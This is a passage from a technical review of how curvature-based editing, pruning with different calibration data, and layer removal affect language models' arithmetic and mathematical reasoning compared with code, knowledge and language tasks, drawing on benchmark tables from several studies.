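| Cost on arithmetic tokens | 0.625 | 6.25 |

Removing the arithmetic direction raises the average loss by only a tenth as much as removing the alternative, so it is removed first. But the loss on arithmetic tokens rises by 6.25. If the unit is nats, the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 520, for example from 90% to less than 0.2%. The model's score on a test of predicting ordinary text would barely change.

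Merullo and colleagues give the same explanation for memorized text. In their explanation, each memorized passage depends on different directions, which are steep for that passage but flat for nearly everything else, and so flat on average. This would reconcile the finding that memorization depends on flat directions with earlier research showing that the loss on a memorized passage curves sharply. Directions that many inputs share have moderate curvature across those inputs, so their average curvature is higher.

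K-FAC probably exaggerates the effect. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out, it assumes that activations and gradients are independent, which they aren't in practice. Suppose 1% of tokens are arithmetic. On those tokens, the arithmetic direction's input pattern has a squared size of 10 and its output gradient has a squared size of 5, and both are zero on all other tokens. The true average curvature is 0.01 × 10 × 5, or 0.5. K-FAC averages the two separately before multiplying, which gives 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. The general direction still gets 5, so the arithmetic direction looks a thousand times less important instead of ten times. Real inputs are rarely zero elsewhere, so the error should be smaller than this, but K-FAC still underestimates the arithmetic direction's importance. An edit based on K-FAC may therefore remove rare but important components that an exact calculation would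 have kept.

### What the edited model could still do

Merullo and colleagues tested the edited model on five kinds of task:

| Task | Retention |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text to consult | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Goodfire's summary of its own research, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, places arithmetic and factual recall on a spectrum between pure memorization and logical reasoning.

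General damage to the model doesn't explain the drop in mathematics. The curvature edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, but so did BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which individual weights to switch off so that a model forgets a given set of passages. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 19.0 to 22.8 with the curvature edit and to 23.6 with BalancedSubnet. But GSM8K accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7% with the curvature edit and only to 61.0% with BalancedSubnet. The comparison isn't perfect, because the curvature edit changed the ranking of likely next tokens more than BalancedSubnet did.

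#### Logic puzzles with written steps

Christ and colleagues had no control task in which the model wrote out its reasoning without doing mathematics. BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, includes one. It asks for the value of expressions such as "False or not (True) and False", and the model works through them in writing. After the edit, the model's score on this task rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, while its score on multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. The edited model can evidently still write out several steps and reach the right answer, at least when the steps involve only true and false.

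Object counting also fell, from 62.4% to 39.6%. But BalancedSubnet also lowered it, to 45.6%, so most of the drop may come from a general sensitivity to damage. Multistep arithmetic is better evidence, because BalancedSubnet left its score almost unchanged at 27.2%.

#### Mathematics and computer science

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, shows a similar contrast. The model's score on mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science went from 26.1% to 26.3%. Most questions have ten options, so guessing gets about 10%. The model kept about 43% of its above-chance score in mathematics and all of it in computer science. These results are only weak evidence about the link between mathematics and code, because answering questions about computer science is not the same as programming.

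Scores also fell by 5.7 points in business, 4.2 in chemistry and 3.7 in physics, perhaps because many of the questions in these subjects require calculations. Health scores fell by 4.4 points, more likely because the model forgot facts.

#### A correct method with a wrong sum

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The intact and edited models both correctly work out, in identical words, that the cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The intact model then adds these to get 260, while the edited model gets 220.

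This is the clearest example of a model getting a calculation wrong while the rest of its reasoning is undamaged, and the error is more specific than most of those MathNeuro caused. But it is only one example, and Merullo and colleagues note that other answers differed more from the originals. The edited model also got both multiplications right.

#### Activity along flat directions

Different texts also activate the components to different degrees. At the input to layer 22, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. Simple sums of two-digit numbers looked more like memorized passages in this respect, and questions with a source text looked more like ordinary text. This matches the order of the damage, as the explanation predicts. It doesn't show that the model uses the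 flattest directions to add, since a direction can be active without affecting the answer.

### Memorized sums or exact calculation

Arithmetic might depend on rarely used directions for either of two reasons. The model may have memorized many sums, as it has memorized passages and facts, or it may calculate them using a method that needs precise components that other text seldom uses. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

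Memorization is plausible for small numbers. There are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and a model with seven billion weights could store them all. The edit also did more damage to rare facts than to common ones. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's CEO, fell by 78%. The frequency ranking is approximate because it came from an earlier OLMo model. If sums are memorized facts, common ones such as 20 + 20 should survive the edit better than rare ones such as 67 + 38.

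The circuit studies suggest that models calculate sums rather than recall them. The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B respond periodically as the sum changes, which would be an odd way to store separate answers. Even the heuristic neurons, which respond to simple patterns such as a range of results, each contribute to many sums. But neither finding comes from OLMo-2, and a model could calculate some sums and remember others.

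Curvature can't show whether the model memorizes sums or computes them, because a low average only means that few tokens depend on a direction. That would also be true of a circuit that could add any two numbers perfectly but was rarely needed. Testing the edited model on larger numbers would be more informative. There are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers, far too many for the model to have seen most of them. Since OLMo's training data is public, researchers could also count how often each sum appears in it and check whether the edit reduces accuracy more on rare sums.

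The position of the edit complicates both explanations. The edit to OLMo-2 starts at layer 23, but in Llama 3 8B, a probe could usually read the answer to a sum from layer 19. If OLMo-2 computes sums at similar layers, it has mostly finished adding before layer 23, and the edit may disrupt the components that refine the sum or turn it into a token.

We also don't know whether these directions involve the same weights that MathNeuro selects. The two methods use some of the same information. MathNeuro measures the size of each input, and the squares of those sizes, divided by the number of tokens, are the diagonal entries of A. A weight whose input is large on math and small on other text is a simple version of the arithmetic direction in the example. But MathNeuro treats each input separately and doesn't use gradients, so the overlap in weights could be large or small, and Merullo and colleagues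 did not measure it.

### Changing the text behind the average

If this explanation is right, a model should keep more of its mathematical ability when researchers use mathematical text to decide which weights to remove. They can test this without measuring curvature. In the invented example, the arithmetic direction looks unimportant because only 1% of tokens depend on it. If arithmetic tokens made up more than 10% of the text, the arithmetic direction's average curvature would exceed the general direction's 5, and researchers would remove the general direction first.

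Pruning methods provide this test because most of them run the model on a small sample of text, called calibration data. SparseGPT (2023) goes through the model one table at a time and looks for a version with many zeros that produces nearly the same outputs:

minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖²

X contains the inputs from the calibration data, W is the original table and Ŵ is the pruned one. Deleting a weight w_q adds an error proportional to w_q² / (H⁻¹)_qq, where H = XXᵀ. H is the table A from K-FAC multiplied by the number of tokens, so an input pattern that is rare in the calibration data contributes little to it. After deleting a weight, SparseGPT adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Wanda uses only the sizes of the inputs from X and doesn't adjust the remaining weights. Neither method uses G, so pruning with them tests the part of the explanation that concerns activations.

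#### Ordinary models

Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of the weights from Llama 3.1 8B with different calibration data. Every sample had the same size, 128 passages of 2,048 tokens. The table shows retention with SparseGPT, averaged over eight runs:

| Calibration data | General | Commonsense | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
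| Web text (C4) | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| Math problems (MetaMath) | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Mixture with extra code | 58.1% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 21.8% |
| Equal mixture of four kinds | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

As predicted, the model keeps more than three times as much of its mathematics, and less of its general ability, when the calibration data is math problems instead of web text. Math text can't simply be better calibration data, because it preserves less of the general ability. Guessing doesn't explain the difference either, because the general tests require a missing word or a short factual answer, with no options to choose from. Guessing does inflate the figures for commonsense, where the questions have two or four options.

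Replacing three-quarters of the general text with commonsense, code and math more than doubles how much mathematical ability the model retains compared with C4, and lowers general ability by one point. This fits the explanation well. If general directions matter on nearly every kind of text, they should stay near the top of the ranking even when little of the sample is general.

But the effect isn't unique to mathematics. Code suffered even more than mathematics from calibration on web text. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, found that even commonsense reasoning benefits from its own data. They removed half the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct with SparseGPT, using either Wikipedia text or questions on a particular subject:

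| Test | Score with Wikipedia text | Score with text on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 41.9% | 45.2% |
| Math | 19.2% | 23.6% |
| Code | 15.3% | 19.3% |

Storing the weights with four bits each instead of deleting them produced the same pattern. In general, pruning seems to damage whatever is rare in the calibration data, including arithmetic.

The two studies had different results on whether data for one exact skill, math or code, protects the other. Xu and colleagues found that math text raised code retention from 0.4% to 19.9%. He and colleagues found that math questions slightly lowered the code score compared with Wikipedia, and that code questions lowered the math score. The difference may be partly because He and colleagues calibrated on questions about code, which may not use the same weights as writing programs.

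#### Selection or adjustment

Math text helped much less with Wanda. In Llama 3.1 8B, Xu and colleagues found that it raised math retention only from 12.4% to 17.9%. Unlike SparseGPT, Wanda doesn't adjust the surviving weights, so much of SparseGPT's gain in Llama may come from adjusting them to suit mathematics, which is closer to a small amount of training than to keeping the right weights.

Qwen2.5 7B provides better evidence. With Wanda, math text raised retention from 28.2% to 52.9%, and only the choice of weights could have caused this. With SparseGPT, math text raised it from 25.8% to 79.2%. In this model at least, the choice of weights greatly affects mathematics, though adjusting the remaining weights seems to add as much again.

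### Calibrating on a model's own reasoning

Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, allow a more precise version of the test. A math problem contains numbers, but most of the calculation happens in the solution. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of calibration data: web text, math problems without solutions, and the same problems followed by the model's own chain of thought. They call using the third kind Reasoning-Aware Compression (RAC).

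DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 93.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. After SparseGPT removed half of its weights, the model scored 74.4% with web text as the calibration data, 81.2% with math problems alone and 90.0% with chains of thought. The last two sets both covered math, so the extra gain must come from the written reasoning. Qwen3 8B, pruned the same way, scored 56.4% with web text, only 47.0% with the problems alone and 86.2% with chains of thought.

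The researchers also compared the activations of the pruned and intact 7B models token by token, on problems they had not used for calibration. Calibrating on the problems alone preserved the activations slightly better on the question, but RAC preserved them better on the solution, which is nearly all of the text. This is good evidence that pruning protects the kind of token used for calibration. The evidence isn't specific to calculation, because a chain of thought also contains planning, checking and ordinary sentences. The same three methods ranked in the same order on programming problems.

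#### Which problems suffer

Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before You Prune*, tested the same 7B model on mathematics of increasing difficulty and on GPQA Diamond, the science test with four options. They also used SparseGPT to remove half the weights:

| Calibration data | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 93.0% | 92.3% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| Web text | 89.4% | 78.3% | 21.7% | 26.6% |
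| Human-written math solutions | 90.8% | 86.7% | 31.3% | 24.4% |
| The model's own solutions | 91.6% | 89.0% | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| Selected solutions of its own | 91.1% | 89.9% | 39.2% | 38.8% |

The last row shows Selective Self-Generated Reasoning (SSGR), a method that keeps only problems the model solved at most three-quarters of the time and favors medium-length solutions.

The GSM8K results don't fit well with the idea that pruning damages arithmetic first. After losing half its weights, which were selected using web text, the model still solved 89.4% of these grade-school problems, which consist mostly of arithmetic. The large losses were on competition problems from MATH and AIME. The model may have had so much mathematical training that its arithmetic no longer depends on rarely used directions. A reasoning model can also check its arithmetic and correct mistakes before it answers.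 Or the pruning may have damaged something else that hard problems need, such as the ability to keep track of a long argument.

The GPQA results support the last possibility. Web text and human-written math solutions both left the model close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's own solutions to math problems raised its score to 34.8%, even though they contained no science. When Xiang and colleagues removed the thinking part and kept only the final write-up, the GPQA score fell to 25.6% and the math scores fell to about the level reached with the human-written solutions. The full solutions seem to have protected the model's habit of thinking at length, which it uses for science as well as mathematics.

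#### Weighting the useful sentences

In *OBC-Prune*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods also protect the weights behind a model's mistakes. Their method, OBC-Prune, collects 128 problems that the model solves in some but not all of 16 attempts, and keeps one correct and one incorrect solution to each. It then measures the influence of each sentence by preventing later tokens from attending to it and checking how much the predictions change. During calibration, influential sentences count for more if they come from correct solutions and less if they come from incorrect ones.

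The researchers compared the four kinds of calibration data with SparseGPT, Wanda and a third pruning method, ALPS, which also adjusts the surviving weights. These are MATH500 scores for the 7B model, which scored 88.6% intact in their tests:

| Method and share of weights removed | Web text | RAC | SSGR | OBC-Prune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 40% | 70.2% | 63.4% | 77.5% | 86.2% |
| Wanda, 50% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 65.6% | 71.6% |
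| ALPS, 40% | 84.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 87.0% |
| ALPS, 50% | 76.0% | 77.6% | 85.2% | 85.8% |

OBC-Prune did best in every row, and the choice of calibration data mattered much more with Wanda than with ALPS. Xu and colleagues found the reverse when they compared Wanda with SparseGPT, which adjusts the surviving weights as ALPS does. SparseGPT was more sensitive to the data. Whether adjusting the weights makes the calibration data more or less important seems to depend on the model and on how much of it researchers remove.

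Reasoning text doesn't always protect mathematics, even when the model itself wrote it. Contrary to the prediction, with Wanda at 40%, RAC was worse than web text by 7 points in the 7B model and 3 points in the 14B model.

RAC also did much worse in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues than in the original study by Lucas and colleagues. For Qwen3 1.7B with half its weights removed by SparseGPT, it scored 37.0%, compared with 64.8% in the original. The ranking of the three reasoning-based methods is therefore less certain than their general advantage over web text.

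The evidence that the sentence weights themselves help is also weak. When Nguyen and colleagues gave every sentence in a solution equal influence, the smallest model's score at 40% fell from 77.4% to 75.0%. Each score has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Choosing problems of the right difficulty may account for much of the improvement.

#### Answers that never end

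Part of the gain in mathematics comes from better calibration data helping pruned models end their answers. Nguyen and colleagues removed half the weights with SparseGPT and counted the MATH500 answers that ran to almost the maximum length. In the 1.5B model, 52.2% of answers did so with web text as calibration data, and the model scored 32.8%. With OBC-Prune, 16.2% did so and the score was 70.6%, compared with 0.8% and 80.2% for the intact model.

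If none of the answers that ran on without finishing were correct, the model pruned with web text got 69% of its finished answers right, compared with 81% for the intact model. This gap is much smaller than the one between their overall scores. The pruned model probably failed to finish the hardest problems most often, so the true loss in mathematical ability is likely to be larger than 12 points. Still, a good part of the benefit of calibrating on reasoning text is that it preserves the model's ability to finish a solution.

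#### The limit of better calibration

Nguyen and colleagues also used SparseGPT to prune 10% to 90% of the weights in the 1.5B and 7B models. The four kinds of calibration data gave similar MATH500 scores up to 30% pruning, as we'd expect if models have enough spare weights that the order of removal hardly matters at first. Scores differed most at 50% and 60%. At 70%, the 7B model solved about 46% of the problems with OBC-Prune, while the 1.5B model solved about 6%. At 80%, both models scored below 5% with every kind of calibration data.

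## Does removing whole layers damage mathematics more than language?

Removing whole layers makes a model faster on ordinary hardware, while setting individual weights to zero throughout the model often doesn't. When Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, it processed about 30% more tokens per second.

### Choosing the layers

Most methods look for layers that seem to do little. A common measure is block influence, which compares the direction of the residual stream before a layer (x) and after it (y):

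block influence = 1 − average of (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The fraction is 1 if the layer leaves the direction unchanged. If the stream is (10, 0), a layer that adds (0, 1) has a block influence of 0.005, and one that adds (0, 10) has a block influence of 0.29. Researchers delete the layers with the lowest block influence.

Later layers tend to score low because the stream grows as each layer adds to it. If the stream is (100, 0), a layer that adds (0, 10) scores only 0.005. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes the apparent redundancy of deep layers to this growth.

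A layer with a low block influence score may still be important. Researchers usually average the score over web text, so a layer can score low even if it is essential for rare inputs. Average curvature has the same limitation.

A simpler method is to remove layers starting from the end, without measuring anything. A slower one is to test the model without each layer in turn, delete the layer that matters least, and repeat. No method works best for every model. Shrestha and colleagues removed seven of Qwen2.5 7B's 28 layers and did some retraining. The model kept 15% of its GSM8K score when they removed layers from the end, 33% when they used block influence, and 58% when they tested layers one by one. Llama did best with block influence.

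### Why so much depth looks redundant

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that models can lose many of their later layers with little effect on their MMLU scores. GSM8K scores fell as soon as any layers were removed, but so did scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday scenes. The tests therefore did not divide simply into mathematics and language.

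The scoring method explains part of the difference. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored MMLU in several ways. Only the earliest layers mattered much when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but removing middle and later layers also lowered the score substantially when the model had to write its answer.

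Scoring a model by comparing four answer options can hide a lot of damage. If the right option has a probability of 40% and the others have 20% each, the model can lose most of that lead and still get full credit. A model that writes out its answer must instead rank the right token above every other token in its vocabulary, usually many times in a row.

Writing out reasoning doesn't by itself make a task fragile, though. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* also tested MMLU with a written chain of thought, and the scores held up about as well as they did without one. Most MMLU questions depend on knowledge, so a slightly wrong sentence in the reasoning may not change the answer.

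Multiple-choice scoring can make mathematics look robust too. Song and colleagues found that removing a single layer from Llama lowered its score by at most six points on MathQA, but by up to 30 on HellaSwag and about 60 on GSM8K. The HellaSwag losses came almost entirely from removing early layers, while the MathQA losses extended to layers in the middle of the model. Llama's MathQA score may have had little room to fall, since guessing gets 20%.

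Correct guesses also make layers look more redundant than they are. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026), Qwen3 1.7B averaged 60.0% on five multiple-choice tests when intact. It averaged 46.1% after losing a quarter of its layers, chosen by block influence, and receiving a light correction fitted on Wikipedia text. The model kept 77% of its original score but only 44% of its performance above chance, because guessing would average 35% on these tests.

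### Recovery training

Shrestha and colleagues retrained their pruned models on answers written by the intact versions. The intact model answered about 90,000 prompts from Dolci, a general instruction dataset, and the pruned model learned to imitate the answers. This worked better than training on the dataset's own answers. Here is how much the models retained after losing about a quarter of their layers, chosen by block influence:

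| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, chance-corrected | GSM8K | HumanEval+ (code) | MBPP+ (code) | XSum (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 71% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 76% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 64% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 64% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% |

Llama's average of 63.4% on the four written tests is much lower than its 90% on multiple choice because of the code tests, not mathematics. Llama kept as much of its GSM8K score as of its chance-corrected multiple-choice score. The chance-corrected figure is sensitive to OpenBookQA, on which even the intact Llama was only nine points above chance, and rises to 86% without that test.

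In the other three models, mathematics suffered more than the multiple-choice tests, by 24 to 45 points after the correction. But losses varied widely among the multiple-choice tests, which the averages don't show. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 74% to 40%, so it kept 31% of its above-chance score, about the same share as it kept on GSM8K.

Removing the same number of layers can damage knowledge and mathematics about equally, or mathematics far more, depending on which layers are removed. When the researchers removed seven layers from the end of Qwen instead, it kept 59% of its above-chance MMLU score but only 15% of its GSM8K score.

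#### Training on GSM8K itself

Shrestha and colleagues also gave mathematics a better chance to recover by fine-tuning all of the pruned models' weights on GSM8K training problems. The intact models wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the pruned models trained twice on about 54,000 of them. For Qwen, the researchers had even chosen which layers to remove based on their effect on GSM8K performance.

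| Model | Intact | Pruned | Best score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

Bad training data may explain part of Mistral's result, since only 43% of the solutions it learned from were correct. The figures for Llama and Qwen were 86% and 94%, so wrong solutions can't explain most of their losses.

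The pruned models can recover more than these scores show. After the general training on Dolci prompts, Llama reached 60.1% on GSM8K and Mistral about 18%, so both did better without the specialized training. Two passes over solutions to one narrow set of problems may be a poor way to repair a model.

A larger amount of general data also helped. With a million self-written answers, about ten times as many as before, the Qwen model pruned by block influence improved from 29.4% to 47.9% on GSM8K. Its score on HumanEval+ rose from 20.7% to 29.9%, but its score on MBPP+ fell from 31.5% to 20.6%, and its summaries got worse. The average retention on the written tests hardly changed.

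### Testing the first digit of the answer

A pruned model might fail GSM8K only because it can't write a long solution. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues gave models 200 short problems with one-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" They checked whether the model gave the correct digit a higher probability than any other as the next token. The model writes nothing, so it can't ramble, loop or lose track of earlier steps.

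Average accuracy across three model families fell from 72.5% to 29% when the models lost a quarter of their layers, and recovered to 51.1% with training on self-written answers. The researchers also had Qwen write out its answers to the same kind of problem:

| Qwen2.5 7B | Next token only | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| Pruned | 37% | 22% |
| Pruned and retrained | 74% | 59% |

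Writing the answer lowered the score by 15 or 16 points at every stage, so pruning did not add to this difficulty. Nearly all of the loss from pruning already appeared when the model had to predict only a single token. This is strong evidence that removing layers damages the calculation itself.

The evidence doesn't show that calculation suffers more than other abilities. Adjusting for the roughly 10% accuracy expected from guessing a digit, the retrained Qwen kept 74% of its above-chance accuracy on these sums, compared with 31% on MMLU. The arithmetic test also requires a model to read the question and recognize that a digit should come next. A useful control would have the model give a digit without calculating, such as the last number in the expression.

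### A few layers that mathematics depends on

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, looked for the layers that matter most by setting all the attention and MLP weights in one layer at a time to zero. In Qwen2.5 7B, the largest drop on GSM8K and MATH500 came from layer 23. In Llama 3.1 8B, it came from layers 15 and 18. Removing one of these critical layers lowered accuracy by 60–80%, while the worst layer for TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, cost only 10–30%. (Both models also failed without certain layers near the beginning, but then they couldn't write coherent text at all.)

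Without layer 23, Qwen still writes fluently and sets up problems correctly. In one example, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. The model correctly gets 0.4 pages per minute and sets up the division of 120 by 0.4, but it gets 2,400 instead of 300. It then divides 2,400 by 60 and gets 30. Without layer 15, Llama makes a similar mistake, calculating 20/8 as 4.

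The two Llama layers closely match the circuit studies. Baeumel and colleagues found that attention in layers 15 and 16 of Llama 3 8B carries the operands to the last token, and Feucht and colleagues found that neurons in the layer 18 MLP of Llama 3.1 8B turn them into a sum. When Nepal and colleagues removed the attention and the MLP separately, both mattered in layer 15. In layer 18, removing only the attention hardly changed performance, while removing only the MLP did as much damage as removing the entire layer. We would expect this if the operands have already reached the last token by layer 18 and only need to be added.

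TriviaQA is a limited comparison because its answers are short and the scorer accepts any response that contains the right name. The experiment shows that mathematics depends on particular layers in a way that recalling facts doesn't, but it doesn't test whether other long, exact tasks depend on the same layers.

#### The same layers after further training

Nepal and colleagues repeated the experiment on four versions of each model: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The critical layers were largely the same in all four versions, at every difficulty level of MATH500. Later training seems to improve how a model uses its existing arithmetic ability without moving that ability to other layers.

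An experiment by Song and colleagues supports this. In the version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, they replaced one layer's attention output table at a time with the table from the original Llama. The GSM8K score never fell by more than six points, so the tables must still be fairly similar. The researchers did not swap the MLPs, which account for most of layer 18's effect.

Nepal and colleagues also tried to explain what makes the layers critical. At each layer, they sorted the tokens in a long prompt into 50 groups by their residual streams and compared the groups with those at layer 0. On math problems, the groups changed most between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, which is where the critical layers are. On TriviaQA questions, the groups changed little. They suggest that these layers relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators,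 to each other. They call the analysis exploratory. It used only one prompt per task, and the trivia prompt was less varied.

#### Evenly spread weights and critical layers

The math-specific weights that MathNeuro identifies are spread about evenly over the layers. This doesn't rule out critical layers, because counting these weights in a layer doesn't measure what the model can't do when that layer is removed.

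Suppose each of 32 layers has 1,000 math-specific weights. In 30 of the layers, these weights make small, overlapping contributions, so the model can lose any one of these layers and still solve most problems. The weights in the other two layers retrieve the numbers and add them, and no other layer can do either job. Removing one of those two layers stops the model from adding, even though it has no more math-specific weights than any other layer.

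Removing a layer also deletes the weights that MathNeuro excludes because they matter for other text too, so we can't tell whether the damage at layer 18 comes from math-specific weights, shared ones or both. Pruning only the weights MathNeuro selects, one layer at a time, would help answer this.

#### Long problems need nearly every layer

Wang and colleagues tested layer removal on harder problems, from the 2024 AIME competition. They removed one layer at a time from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model made from Qwen2.5 7B, and found that almost every layer mattered. The test has only 30 problems, so the results for single layers are imprecise, but the contrast with GSM8K is large.

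The length of the solutions may explain the difference. If removing an unimportant layer gives each token a 0.01% chance of starting a fatal mistake, a 200-token GSM8K solution has a 98% chance of containing no such mistake, but an 8,000-token AIME solution has only a 45% chance. GSM8K scores would then drop noticeably only when an essential layer is removed, while AIME scores would drop when almost any layer is removed.

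Wang and colleagues also found that removing two or three layers from Qwen3 8B sharply lowered its scores on MATH500, AIME and the science test GPQA Diamond, while its MMLU score declined gradually. Giving the model more time to think no longer helped much. Since its GPQA score fell too, the damage affects long reasoning in general, not only mathematics.

The pruned models often got stuck in loops. The researchers counted an answer as looping if it repeated any sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. In Qwen3 8B, the share of looping answers rose from 10% to 40% with one layer removed by block influence, and to 100% with two. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples nearly eliminated these loops, but as with the short sums, fixing the writing did not fully restore the reasoning, and accuracy remained well below the intact model's.

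### Removing half the layers and training for longer

In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) made two smaller models from Llama 3.1 8B, each with 4.5 billion parameters. Minitron-4B-Depth has 16 layers instead of 32. Minitron-4B-Width keeps all 32 layers but has a smaller residual stream and fewer neurons per layer. They trained both on 94 billion tokens by distillation, in which the smaller model learns to match the larger one's probabilities for each next token.

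For the depth model, they removed a continuous run of layers, chosen by its effect on WinoGrande, the two-option language test. This gave a WinoGrande score of 59.5% before training, while removing 16 layers chosen individually left the model at chance. No math test influenced the choice. Here are the scores after distillation:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Half the layers | Narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
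| MMLU | 65.3% | 58.7% | 60.5% |
| WinoGrande | 77.3% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
| GSM8K | 48.6% | 16.8% | 41.2% |
| MBPP (code) | 42.3% | 30.7% | 32.4% |

This comparison is the best evidence that missing layers hurt mathematics in particular. The two smaller models, one narrower and one with half the layers, are the same size and had the same amount of training. They differ by about two points on the code test and less than two on each language test, but by 24 points on GSM8K. A likely reason is that calculation takes several steps in a fixed order, such as fetching the numbers, adding them and turning the result into a token. The narrower model can still do all of these in sequence, while the model with half the layers may have lost some of them. But this is only one pair of models, and removing different layers might have produced a smaller gap.

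The gap narrowed after further training. Sreenivas and colleagues fine-tuned both models on math and code, then on instructions and preferences. The depth model then scored 71.1% on GSM8K and the width model 79.8%, compared with 83.8% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. On the coding test HumanEval, the depth model scored 42.7% and the width model 47.0%, compared with 72.6% for Llama. The depth model was therefore much closer to Llama in mathematics than in coding.

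Shrestha and colleagues also tested the depth model, but got a much worse result. Only the version from before the math and code training is public, so they fine-tuned it on answers to Dolci prompts. It then scored 23.9% on GSM8K, which is 49% of the original base model's score, and kept 34% of the base model's score on MBPP+. Pruning had cut accuracy on the short sums from 58% to 13%, close to chance, and neither the distillation nor the fine-tuning restored it.

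The two results are compatible, because Sreenivas and colleagues trained specifically on mathematics. Their model's 71.1% suggests that a model with half its layers can relearn much of its arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues treat their Minitron result as only suggestive, because the model lost twice the share of layers that their own models did, and its designers used a different selection method and different training data.

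Milder pruning with much more training can work better still. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter reasoning model whose layers mostly use Mamba, a substitute for attention. NVIDIA cut the model from 62 layers to 56 and made the remaining layers narrower. In early tests with only six billion tokens of distillation, the average reasoning score was 51.5% with 56 layers, 47.4% with 54 and 44.9% with 52, so NVIDIA kept 56. After more than 130 billion tokens of distillation, followed by reinforcement learning, the smaller model performed about as well as the original on most tests, so removing a tenth of the layers evidently doesn't have to cause lasting damage to reasoning.

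### Mathematics, code and other exact work

In many of these experiments, removing layers damages coding ability at least as much as mathematics. Shrestha and colleagues removed just two layers, chosen by block influence, and did some retraining. Their Llama model kept 93% of its original score on GSM8K, 81% on HumanEval+ and 73% on MBPP+. Qwen kept 88% on GSM8K, 69% on HumanEval+ and 71% on MBPP+, compared with 91% on summarization.

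The code errors resemble the arithmetic errors. In one example, the pruned model writes a sensible program to count the changes needed to turn a list into a palindrome, but closes a square bracket with a round one, so the program can't run. In Qwen, removing layer 23, the critical layer for mathematics, also sharply increased the number of mismatched brackets, so that layer is not specific to mathematics.

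Shrestha and colleagues tested this skill directly with 200 Python expressions, each missing its final closing bracket. Qwen supplied the correct bracket 85% of the time when intact, 40% after pruning and 49.5% after retraining. Guessing at random among the three kinds of bracket would be right about 33% of the time. Measured against that baseline, the retrained model kept only 31% of its ability to match brackets, compared with 74% of its ability to do short sums.

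Removing layers sometimes damages language tasks more than mathematics. Mistral kept only 7% of its summarization score after retraining, much less than it kept in mathematics or code. With only two layers removed from the end, Llama kept 87% of its GSM8K score but 4% of its summarization score. The likely cause is that the models don't stop when they should. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layer 24 from Mistral made it keep writing after a valid answer. Extra text can ruin a summary, but it does less harm to a math solution if the scorer can still find the final answer.

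Removing whole layers usually does the most damage to tasks that require exact intermediate results, which include code and long scientific reasoning as well as mathematics. Removing different layers can shift the damage to factual knowledge or summarization. Comparing the two Minitron models suggests that mathematics may be especially sensitive to lost depth, but mathematics had an advantage over code in later training, which suggests the opposite. Researchers have traced the damage most closely at layer 18 of Llama, where the simplest explanation is that they removed the MLP that performs addition.

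## What happens to mathematics when a trained model's attention is replaced?

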